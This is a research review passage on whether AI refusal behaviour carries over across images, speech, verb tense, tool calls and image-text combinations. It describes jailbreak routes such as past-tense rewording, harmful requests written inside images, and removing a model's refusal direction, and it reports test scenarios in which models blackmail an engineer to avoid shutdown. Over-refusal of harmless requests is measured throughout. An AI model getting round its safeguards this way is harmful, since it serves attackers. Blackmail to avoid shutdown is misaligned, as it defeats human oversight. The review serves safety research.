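False refusals of safe photographs reached 10.3 percent at most. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6 percent of them, but its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal. The other four models kept their scores.

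The task makes the method look slightly better than it is. It isn't clear that a model should refuse to caption a violent picture, so some of the low refusal rates before steering may reflect a sensible policy rather than a failure to generalize.

Before steering, the models refused at most 0.5 percent of the safe images, so these results don't look like entanglement, in which the format pushes harmless requests toward refusal. Images do share a large component along the refusal direction, but the models' later layers must already discount it, and it caused trouble mainly when researchers tried to amplify it. The models' own error was to miss unsafe images. A direction learned from text could be used to identify many of these, so the separation between safe and unsafe images was not lost. The misses could come from a shift away from refusal or from a higher refusal threshold for images, and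 these experiments do not distinguish between the two.

The same direction also increased refusal on videos, with the zero point again taken from still images. On a set of unsafe videos with innocent written prompts, refusal rose from 29 to 88 percent in Qwen3-VL, from 26 to 78 in Qwen3.5 and from 29 to 69 in Molmo2. In InternVL it rose only from 5 to 12 percent, while a classifier trained on harmful multimodal data raised it to 77. The set contains no harmless videos, so much of this refusal could be indiscriminate.

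LLaVA 1.5, an older model, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions, but a direction computed from those 33 still raised its refusal of unsafe images by 28 points.

### Do images push toward refusal or away from it?

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* reports a displacement in the opposite direction, which is a shift in the terms used earlier. Adding an image moved activations toward the side the model treats as safe, so the model underestimated the harm.

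The two findings can both be true because they use different reference points. D'Incà and colleagues measured an image's component from the origin of activation space, while the other finding comes from comparing an image request with the same request in text only. An image request can score high on the first measure and still score lower than its written version. Models may also differ, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Pixtral 12B did in their reactions to a blank image.

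A third account is closer to lost separation. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that non-text input brings harmful and harmless requests closer together along the text refusal direction. The further the modality shifts the activations, the smaller the separation and the more often attacks succeed. Counteracting the shift restored the separation. A correction that is the same for every input cannot do this at the layer where it acts, for the reason given above, so any such recovery must happen in later layers, which are nonlinear. The paper does describe models regaining their ability to recognise harm as processing continued. If so, the harm was still represented somewhere, but the shifted activations kept later layers from using it.

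*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) found something similar in models that take text, images and sound together. The refusal signal shrank in the middle layers, but a single refusal direction held across modalities. Adding small modules that set the steering strength for each input raised refusal of harmful requests from 69.9 to 91.2 percent. A signal that weakens but keeps its direction should respond to amplification, as this one did, unless it has become too weak to amplify.

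### Borrowing the signal from harmful words

Xiao and colleagues use the term "cross-modal safety drift" for cases in which an image makes an innocent written request harmful, even if the image is innocent too. They read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL. Of these, 37 percent did not address the risky element in the image. The other 63 percent addressed it without raising any concern, for instance by giving advice on a mechanical item that the model had correctly identified as a firearm.

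They interpret the larger group as evidence of a weak link between perceiving a risk and making a safety decision, which is the third view. But a model can recognise a firearm without representing the question about it as harmful. In that case, the failure happens before any link to refusal is involved.

Their measurements of attention have a similar weakness. Openly harmful words in requests received 16.2 percent of the attention to text, while the harmful parts of images received 3.0 percent of the attention to the image. Images usually contribute many more tokens than a short request, so any one part would tend to get a smaller share. The measurements also compare requests that the models refused with ones they answered.

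In a more informative steering experiment, Xiao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful written requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for risky image requests that it answered, and added the result to the activations for those image requests. The models' tendency to refuse rose sharply. It generally rose for harmless image questions too, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, it rose much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. Both layers come just before those where refusal mainly forms. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the early signal as awareness of a possible risk, which later layers check against the input.

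There is a simpler explanation. Write μ_text for the average refused text request and μ_image for the average risky image request. Adding the difference to the average image request gives

μ_image + (μ_text − μ_image) = μ_text.

The intervention moves the average risky image request exactly to the position of a refused one. A harmless image request starts from a different position, so the same shift moves it elsewhere. A larger effect on risky requests is therefore partly built into the method. D'Incà and colleagues' direction is better evidence of transfer because they computed it from text alone.

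The selectivity still shows that risky and harmless image requests differ at those layers in a way that affects later layers. Xiao and colleagues then froze the model and adjusted the direction by training, so that it still affected risky requests but not harmless ones. This improved safety on several benchmarks with little loss of general ability.

### Spoken requests

Speech should be an easier case than pictures, since a recording of a request contains the same words as its written version. Most audio language models attach a speech encoder to a language model that has already learned to refuse. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines whether refusal of a spoken request depends on the encoder side or on the language model.

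They used a synthetic voice to read out 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects. To measure how strongly a model leans toward refusing, they compared its scores z for possible first words of the reply:

G = log Σ_R e^z − log Σ_C e^z,

where R is a list of words that open refusals and C a list of words that open compliant answers. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 6.85 on harmful speech, which makes a refusal opening roughly 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Foo and Lee then removed the refusal direction at one place in the network at a time, and tested the effect on kinds of harm they had not used to compute it.

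Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model lowered G by 7.10, enough to erase the lean toward refusal. Removing the corresponding direction where the speech signal enters the language model changed G by only 0.01. G still depended on the sound, since silencing the encoder altogether lowered it by 4.7. The encoder side seems to lack a refusal direction of its own, or at least one that this kind of test can find.

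They also computed a direction from written requests, using the language model alone. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99 percent of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. On written requests, removing the speech direction had 73 percent of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76, so they overlap heavily but are not identical.

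| Model | Spoken harmful requests refused | G before removal | Change in G after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | not comparable | 24% |
| Voxtral Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |

The first three models also answered at least 80 percent of the harmless speech, so their harm gaps are at least 63 points. In these models, refusal generalizes fairly well to clear synthetic speech. A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost nothing. Foo and Lee report refusal rates only for speech, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the models refuse less than they would for written requests.

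The last column is a warning about internal measurements. Removal lowered G by similar amounts in four models, but it turned three quarters of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA's. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher values of G, so they may still have leaned toward refusal afterwards. (The values before removal and the changes come from separate runs, so subtracting one from the other is only a rough guide.)

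At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe could separate harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.997), yet removing the direction there lowered G by only 0.10. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, G fell by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when the direction is removed at only one layer. But removing it at layer 15 alone also has a large effect, so it is unclear how much the earlier layers contribute.

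Much of what the direction captures may be the form of the requests, because the harmful ones were commands in natural English and the harmless ones came from templates. When natural harmless requests replaced the templated ones, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. It was still much larger than at layer 8, so the conclusion about location is better supported than any claim that the direction represents harm.

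### Harmful words in harmless scenes

A recording can also contain information that a transcript leaves out. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) adds background sound to 500 spoken lines that sound harmful alone. The sound comes from scenes where the same words are innocent, such as a kitchen, a game or an emergency. Human raters judged 95 percent of a sample of the combined recordings harmless. Refusal rates on the combined recordings ranged from 17.8 to 66.2 percent across twelve models.

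Yang and colleagues also tested the spoken lines without background sound. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful recordings refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. The refusal rate for speech alone and the harm gap can both be calculated from that score.

| Model | Speech alone refused | Same speech in a harmless scene refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% | 66 points |
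| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% | 20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% | −1 point |

GPT-Audio refused the same share of requests with and without the background scene. The large gaps at the top of the table are harder to interpret because background noise can also obscure the words, so a model may fail to refuse because it didn't recognize the request.

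Adding a written description of the background lowered false refusals in all twelve models, which suggests that they used the context more effectively as text than as sound. The failure on these recordings looks like lost separation, because the innocent and harmful recordings have identical transcripts and a refusal signal that depends mainly on words cannot distinguish them. The speaker's voice also sometimes affected refusals when it should not have. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 percent of the recordings with a male voice and 41.8 percent with a female one.

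Asking three of the models to reason about the whole scene before replying cut false refusals by 23 to 26 points, though Yang and colleagues do not report how this affected correct refusals. Steering three open models away from refusal reduced both false and correct refusals and slightly worsened the combined score, so the direction acted as a general control on refusal. *SARSteer* (2025) tries to avoid this general effect in speech models. It derives a steering vector by adding refusal text to a spoken request, then removes the part that overlaps with activations for harmless speech, much as D'Incà and colleagues remove what all images share.

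### A shared representation or only a usable one

Adding a refusal direction can make a model decline a harmless request, as it did with the question about yoga, so a high refusal rate after steering does not prove that the model detected harm in a picture. The evidence is stronger when the steered model does not refuse harmless inputs.

In D'Incà and colleagues' experiments most of them did, because the text direction was also used to choose which images to steer. It selected many unsafe photographs and excluded most safe ones, so some of what distinguishes harmful from harmless text also distinguishes harmful from harmless pictures. An outside intervention can use this shared part of the representation, but the experiments don't show that the models use it themselves, and the models mostly did not refuse before steering.

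Removing a direction computed from text is the stronger test, because if the model then stops refusing harmful speech, it was relying on something that lies along that direction. Foo and Lee's result for Qwen2.5-Omni passes this test, at least for the start of the reply. But all their recordings were word-for-word readings, and the model may turn speech into something like an internal transcript before judging it. DeSTA2.5 receives an actual transcript along with the sound. Speech and text may therefore share only a representation of words, not a separate concept of harm.

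Pictures without words would better test whether a model uses the same refusal signal for text and images. Qwen3.5, for example, refuses about a fifth of unsafe photographs on its own. Researchers could remove the refusal direction learned from text and show the model those photographs again. If it stopped refusing them but still captioned safe photographs as before, it would be using the same signal for both modalities. If it kept refusing, its refusal of pictures would depend on something other than that direction.

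## Whether safety training in one format carries over to others

Steering shows what a finished model's activations can do, but not much about what particular training taught it. A more direct way to compare the three views is to change the safety training in one format and measure refusal in a format left out of that training. Under the first view, new refusals should be limited to inputs similar to the training examples, unless other data already link the two formats. Under the second, refusals should carry over only to the extent that the model represents harm in the same way in both formats. Under the third, they should carry over wherever the later layers use the same mechanism to turn harm into refusal.

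Researchers usually include some harmless requests in such experiments, but rarely difficult ones in the left-out format.

### A synonym that refusal did not reach

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, ran a small version of this experiment on Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters that generates both text and images. They used feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. They first fine-tuned the model to draw feet in response to the phrase "secondary balance units", which returns fewer than ten search results online. They then fine-tuned it to refuse requests for feet, using 110 written requests for pictures of feet, each paired with a refusal, and 110 requests for other pictures, each paired with agreement. The refusal examples did not include the rare phrase.

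The resulting models refused 89 percent of requests that used the ordinary word, 24 percent of those that used the rare phrase, and none of the requests for other things, such as a bench. The 24 percent is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of the runs never refused requests that used the phrase, so the third must have refused about 72 percent of them. The training data evidently fitted more than one rule, and the seed determined which rule each run learned.

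This looks like a failure of substitutivity, but it is unclear whether the model had learned that the two expressions were synonyms. Aerni and colleagues also taught Janus-Pro and a smaller model invented names for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, using only pictures as examples. Both models then accurately drew new combinations of the named features, the kind of compositional generalization SCAN tests. Yet on multiple-choice questions about what the names meant, they did little better than chance. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97 percent of its pictures, but on questions about the position names it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

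The model had likewise learned "secondary balance units" only as an instruction for drawing, while the refusal training used text. Refusal might have carried over better to a synonym that the model had learned from reading. The third run is also hard to interpret because the harmless requests all used ordinary words, so the model may have learned to refuse requests for feet under any name, or merely to refuse odd phrases.

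### Adding the missing tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models answered many more harmful requests when these were in the past tense. They then tried the remedy implied by the first view, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on 50 other harmful requests, so it had to combine the newly trained tense with content that this fine-tuning had not covered.

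A harmful request counted as answered if the model gave a harmful reply in any of 20 attempts. To measure over-refusal, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 borderline harmless requests on the same topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
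| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were thus enough to close the gap, even for requests outside the training set. In the grid of contents and formats, training covered half of a new column, and refusal generalized to the rest. This is good evidence for the first view and for the hope that each new format needs only a few examples.

Every row had the same number of refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations varied from about 900 in the last row to about 19,000 in the second. Over-refusal therefore depended heavily on the ratio of ordinary conversations to refusals. Eliminating the last harmful answers raised over-refusal from 6 to 22 percent, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

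The harmless requests came from the benchmark and were not converted to the past tense, so the harm gap in the past tense is unknown. A model that had learned to refuse every question about how people once did something would also score 0 percent in the middle column. Over-refusal rose even on requests outside the past tense, which suggests that part of the repair was a general shift towards refusal.

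The published results for the fine-tuned models cover only the present and past tenses. Testing the future tense too would have made the experiment more informative, because the original GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered 25 percent of harmful requests in that tense. If training on the past tense had reduced that figure without increasing false refusals, the model would have learned something broader than how to handle specific tenses.

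The gap persisted as models improved. In May 2026, *PAST2HARM* still attributed it to refusal data written mostly in the present tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast the failure to generalize across tenses with earlier evidence that preference training tends to generalize from one language to others. Transfer between languages is still uneven, and Llama 3.1 8B gives many harmful answers in Yoruba. The contrast seems odd, since translation changes every word of a request while a change of tense alters only a few. Models may transfer better between languages because their pretraining data contain a lot of translated text, from which they can learn that two languages are interchangeable. Tense may also affect more than format. Questions about the past are more often innocent, and a model may have learned this from its data. If so, it fails partly because it misjudges what the user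 wants.

### From text to images

Training on text can also change how a model responds to images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning that makes chosen outputs less likely. They minimized

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep,

where L_harm is the model's loss on a harmful reply and L_refuse is its loss on a refusal of the same request. The minus sign means that training pushes the probability of the harmful reply down. L_keep measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions drift from those of the original.

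They applied this unlearning to two open vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, using text alone and changing only the language model. They also trained versions on images, with either the same kind of unlearning or ordinary refusal fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's replies that an automatic classifier judged unsafe. The first image set pairs harmful pictures with innocent wording, and the second contains many kinds of attack.

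| Training | Harmful text | Images, first set | Images, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 76 | 38 |
| Unlearning on text | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Unlearning on pictures of written requests | 11 | 28 | 21 |
| Refusal fine-tuning on pictures of written requests | 15 | 61 | 38 |
| Refusal fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Text-only unlearning worked better on images than training on a narrow set of images did. Refusal fine-tuning on varied image attacks worked almost as well, but its training data came from the same collection as the second test set. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than the modality. This supports a version of the first view in which developers lack examples of different harms more than they lack examples in different formats.

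The loss may also explain the transfer. A harmful reply is text whether the request came as a sentence or a photograph, so making harmful replies less likely can affect every input format at once. Refusal fine-tuning, by contrast, only links a refusal to particular requests. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try ordinary refusal fine-tuning on the text data, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

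The tests of harmless inputs covered only everyday questions. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on questions about ordinary images stayed at about 68 percent, but a model that refused to discuss any picture of a knife or a pill could score nearly as well. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be over-refusal.

### Other layouts, and the opposite direction

In July 2026, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues) repeated the experiment with three models that connect images to the language model differently. LLaVA 1.5 uses a small projection, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS feeds image information into attention layers throughout the language model. After unlearning on text, each model answered under 5 percent of 500 harmful requests written out in images.

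Balaji and colleagues then made 90 new images of written requests in eleven styles, all on subjects that the unlearning had covered. This time the models failed to refuse 58 to 69 percent of them. Not all of these replies were harmful, since unlearned models often produce repetitive or incoherent text. A classifier judged between 16 and 39 percent of replies unsafe, but human annotators found that it missed 74 percent of the unsafe replies from unlearned models. The true rate of unsafe replies probably lies between the classifier's figure and the non-refusal rate. The earlier transfer had therefore covered only one way of laying out text in an image, though it had seemed to cover the whole modality.

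They also tested the opposite direction by training the models on 1,500 harmful requests with images and then asking them 72 text questions about the same subjects.

| Model | Text questions not refused, before | After | Judged unsafe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 74% | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| IDEFICS | 100% | 32% | 32% | 10% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over better from text to images than from images to text, and that transfer from images to text depends on how a model joins the two. But the two tests were not equally hard. The test of transfer to images used one style of image, while the test of transfer to text used six styles of question. These included academic and industrial questions that have legitimate answers, so a model should not refuse all 72 questions, and InstructBLIP's near-total refusal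 may not be the best result in the table.

One measurement bears on the second and third views. In LLaVA, text unlearning reduced answers to the 500 images from 86 to 1 percent, yet the model's activations for harmful images hardly changed, with a similarity to the original activations of 0.95, where 1 means no change. Balaji and colleagues infer that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing but left the representation of the images largely unchanged. If so, that representation already contained enough information for the model to refuse, which is consistent with the third view. But these images contained words, and in the other models and directions, more transfer generally came with larger changes in the activations.

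They tried to strengthen transfer by updating only the parts of the language model that most affect the other modality. They found these parts using 50 examples in that modality, which they did not train on. After training on images, LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers to text questions was 1 percent, compared with 14 percent with ordinary unlearning. But it did not refuse more often, because much of its output was incoherent. Results also varied erratically with how many parts they updated. On the 90 new images, IDEFICS failed to refuse 98 percent of the time when they updated 10 percent of the parts, 22 percent when they updated 30 percent, and 4 percent when they updated 50 percent. They picked the best setting for each model after seeing such results, so the gains are probably overstated.

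### From refusing in words to not calling a tool

Cartagena and Teixeira found that refusal in chat often doesn't prevent tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested whether training on written refusals reduces this problem in seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with answers. None of these examples mentioned a tool.

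In the test, each model could call a tool that fetches a web page. Nawal and colleagues gave the model a page's address and asked for help with one of 296 harmful tasks absent from training. For the harmless version, they asked for a summary of the same page. If we treat not calling the tool as a refusal, the harm gap is the percentage of harmless requests that led to a call minus the percentage of harmful requests that did.

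| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | After | Calls on harmless requests, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% | 10 | 68 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% | 15 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% | 30 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100% | 30 | 1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0% | 0% | 56 | 0 |
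| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 88 | 0 |

In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points, and the models still made nearly all the harmless calls. Training on eighty examples of refusing in words had therefore reduced harmful actions too, which is more transfer than coverage of the fine-tuning data would predict. Llama 3.2 also improved, but it made a fifth fewer harmless calls. The other three runs failed because Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool altogether and Qwen wrote tool calls over and over.

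Nawal and colleagues call the experiment a pilot. They used one training recipe and one random seed per model, so the failed runs might have succeeded with a gentler recipe. Summary requests are also an easy control, because they are easy to tell from harmful tasks. The study includes harmless requests about the harmful topics, such as requests for protective advice, which would have been a harder test for the fine-tuned models.

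A model that does not call the tool may still give a harmful answer from memory. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B did this on 59.5 percent of harmful requests, so its 88-point gap in the table makes the model look much better than it was. The three models with clean results did so in at most 4.7 percent of cases before fine-tuning.

A steering experiment may explain why the results varied. Nawal and colleagues computed a refusal direction from requests without tools and strengthened it as the model decided whether to make a call. Compared with a random direction of the same strength, this reduced calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1, but increased them by 12 in Qwen. Fine-tuning on refusals reduced harmful calls in the same order, and again increased them in Qwen. Text refusals thus seem to carry over to tool use to the extent that the model's text-refusal direction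 already influences its calls. This is only a promising pattern, because there were just four models and the steering strength was chosen separately for each.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so the refusals they counted could have been reactions to what the calls returned. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, 33.6 percent of harmful calls across the original models came with a written refusal in the same turn, before the page had arrived, so those refusals could not have been reactions to its contents.

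### Unused tools in the training data

A developer can also add the missing format to the training directly. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company later added tool definitions to these environments and varied the system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them.

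This substantially reduced misconduct in a quite different test, in which the model faces fictional dilemmas and can use tools to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues had considered whether other parts of training encouraged such behaviour, and concluded that gaps in the safety data were largely responsible.

This result is close to what the first view predicts, because the new examples covered the same harms as before in a new setting. They may have worked by weakening the association between tool descriptions and taking action, an association that Pan, Yang and colleagues suspected in Llama 3.1 8B. But Anthropic changed the standing instructions at the same time as the tools, and the test measures the model's own misconduct rather than its refusal of harmful requests.

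### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of writing the training examples. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, each with a reply in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the model's rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new replies under instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Both sets used the same kind of dilemma and showed the assistant behaving well, so the difference came from how the replies were written.

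In a third dataset, which was less similar to the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice in an ordinary chat, with no tools. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated tests. Training on advice in chat therefore carried over to how the model acted with tools.

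The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action. But rewriting could also have corrected bad advice, so the experiment does not fully establish whether the improvement came from better explanations or from better advice.

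*Beyond Shallow Alignment* makes a similar comparison for refusal itself. It fine-tuned two versions of each of three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. One version learned from the replies alone, and the other from replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe. The paper tested both versions on 420 harmful prompts in seven forms, including direct requests and two encodings, and on 2,000 harmful requests in more varied disguises. It measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the rate without reasoning in the training data, then the rate with it.

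| Model | Harmful answers, seven forms | Harmful answers, varied disguises | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% → 7% | 48% → 45% | 60% → 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% → 8% | 44% → 39% | 36% → 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% → 4% | 35% → 37% | 62% → 24% |

Reasoning reduced both harmful answers and false refusals on the seven forms, so it cannot have worked by making the models refuse more of everything. Gemma's false refusals almost disappeared. Reasoning made little difference on the varied disguises, so its benefit extended to only some changes of form. Each form had only 60 prompts, so the totals are weak evidence about encodings in particular. The harmless requests were in plain English, so the harm gap in the other forms was not measured.

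A third version of each model used preference training and had the lowest rate of harmful answers on the varied disguises. It was also trained on 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, with more of them about safety, so preference training may not account for the whole difference.

The refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasons. Training with reasons therefore seems to produce a different computation, not just a stronger version of the same one. This difference does not show that the new computation represents harm independently of format. Models trained with reasons also write out their reasoning before they reply, which could help by itself, as writing out intermediate steps did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

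OpenAI has taught reasons on a much larger scale through deliberative alignment, which trained o1 and o3 to recall the safety policy. Yuan and colleagues describe how a second model with access to the policy removes examples with unsafe answers before training. Yet when Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two early o1 models on past-tense requests, in at least one of 20 attempts o1-preview gave a harmful answer to 78 percent of the requests and o1-mini to 84 percent. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, reached 88 percent. These percentages do not reflect that the o1 models' answers were often less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

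When the model failed to refuse, the summary of its reasoning typically described the request as one that might be harmful, then treated it as a question about history, and the model answered. The wording of the request had supplied a reason to comply despite the possible harm, which is different from a missing link between recognizing harm and refusing.

Yuan and colleagues also compared classic refusal training with GPT-5's reward for safe and helpful outputs, using two otherwise similar models. The model trained with GPT-5's reward gave safer replies to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe replies to openly malicious ones. The gain was on requests where the user's intent was unclear, which are also the requests where rewording has the most effect on a judgment based on intent. Testing both models on translated, encoded and image versions of each request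 would show whether the advantage extends to other formats.

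## When harm appears only in the combination of parts

When a user translates or encodes a harmful request, the harm is still there, and a model that can read the format can find it. In other requests, the text and picture are harmless separately but harmful in combination, so the model has to consider how they relate to detect the harm.

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook studied this problem as a task for hate speech classifiers in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). In one of their examples, the caption "love the way you smell today" is friendly by itself but becomes an insult over a picture of a skunk. In another, "look how many people love you" becomes an insult over a picture of a tumbleweed.

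A rule that refuses whenever one part is harmful would miss both insults. Adding up separate scores for the parts doesn't work either. Suppose a classifier scores each caption and each picture, and flags a meme if the sum exceeds a threshold τ. To catch both insults, it needs

s(smell) + s(skunk) > τ and s(love) + s(tumbleweed) > τ.

Swapping the pictures produces two memes that make little sense but insult nobody, so the classifier also needs

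s(smell) + s(tumbleweed) ≤ τ and s(love) + s(skunk) ≤ τ.

No choice of scores satisfies all four conditions, because the first pair requires the four scores to add up to more than 2τ and the second pair requires the same sum to be at most 2τ.

A linear classifier on a linearly factorized representation adds up a separate score for each part. Detecting harm that appears only in the combination therefore requires a further, nonlinear step in which the parts interact.

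The dataset contains 10,000 memes. For hateful memes, annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make the meme harmless. These variants serve the same purpose as the matched harmless requests in the harm gap, since a classifier that reads only captions cannot distinguish a hateful meme from a variant that changes only the picture. On a balanced test, trained annotators were right 84.7 percent of the time, a text-only classifier 62.8 percent, and the best classifier using both text and picture 69.5 percent. The design is still useful, although those classifiers are now outdated.

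Many later safety tests for chat models lacked this control. *VLSBench* (2024) found that the written question often gave the harm away, so models could pass image-text tests after safety training on text alone. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that models may rely on shortcuts from one modality instead of interpreting the text and image together.

### Labelling the parts and the whole

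*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) labels each image, each text and each pair separately as unsafe, borderline or safe. Unsafe material promotes or encourages harm. Borderline material deals with a harmful subject without intent to cause harm, as in a history lesson, and a model should answer it with care. Everything else is safe.

The image, the text and the pair can each be labeled safe, borderline or unsafe, which allows 27 patterns, but only 17 occur in practice. For example, unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe. An unsafe image doesn't always do so, since a violent historical photograph with a question about its period can be a borderline pair.

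The researchers built the benchmark by having a language model propose subjects for images, such as the roof of a tall building, and then finding real photographs to match. A model then wrote a text for each photograph, aiming for particular labels for the text alone and for the pair. Three people labelled every item. One unsafe pair combines a picture of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. The finished set has 8,187 pairs in 15 categories of harm, of which 2,186 are safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe.

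Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 models and plotted results for five of them by the safety labels of the image, the text and the pair. When all three were unsafe, the models labelled about 90 percent of pairs correctly. When the image and the text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent. Random guessing among three labels would score 33 percent. The scoring is strict, because a model that labelled such a pair borderline got no credit for partly detecting the harm.

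The models also made the opposite mistake, giving safe and borderline pairs too severe a label when one part was unsafe. Giving each pair the label of its worse part would produce both errors. But that rule would mislabel every unsafe pair with two safe parts. The models labeled some of those pairs correctly, so they must combine the parts to some extent.

When borderline pairs were counted as safe, the best models were GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. They had an F1 score of 74.6 out of 100, compared with 91 for human annotators. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.

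### Right about both parts, wrong about the pair

In 34 percent of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly when it saw each alone. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that weak image processing cannot explain these errors and that the models cannot combine the parts. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model can correctly label a photograph safe without noticing that the roof is high above the ground, the detail that matters once the text is added. In the other 66 percent of errors, the model had misjudged at least one part, so better judgement of single parts might also help.

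Question answering has a similar problem. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", in which a model can answer each step of a question but not the whole. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models. A model may know that Martin Scorsese directed *Cape Fear* and know when Scorsese was born, yet fail to give the birth year of the film's director. The gap is

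gap = (all steps right but whole question wrong) / (all steps right).

The gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. Reasoning models did better, with a gap of 18 percent for o4-mini compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

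The 34 percent in VLSU is a share of the errors on pairs, so it is not directly comparable to the gap. If it holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mislabelled 34.6 percent of pairs, the model would have got both parts right and the pair wrong in about 12 percent of all cases. Gemini labelled 72 percent of images and 81 percent of texts correctly, so it was right about both parts in 53 to 72 percent of cases. Dividing the 12 percent by this range gives a gap of 16 to 22 percent. This is close to o4-mini's figure, but a model can guess one of three labels far more easily than a birth year.

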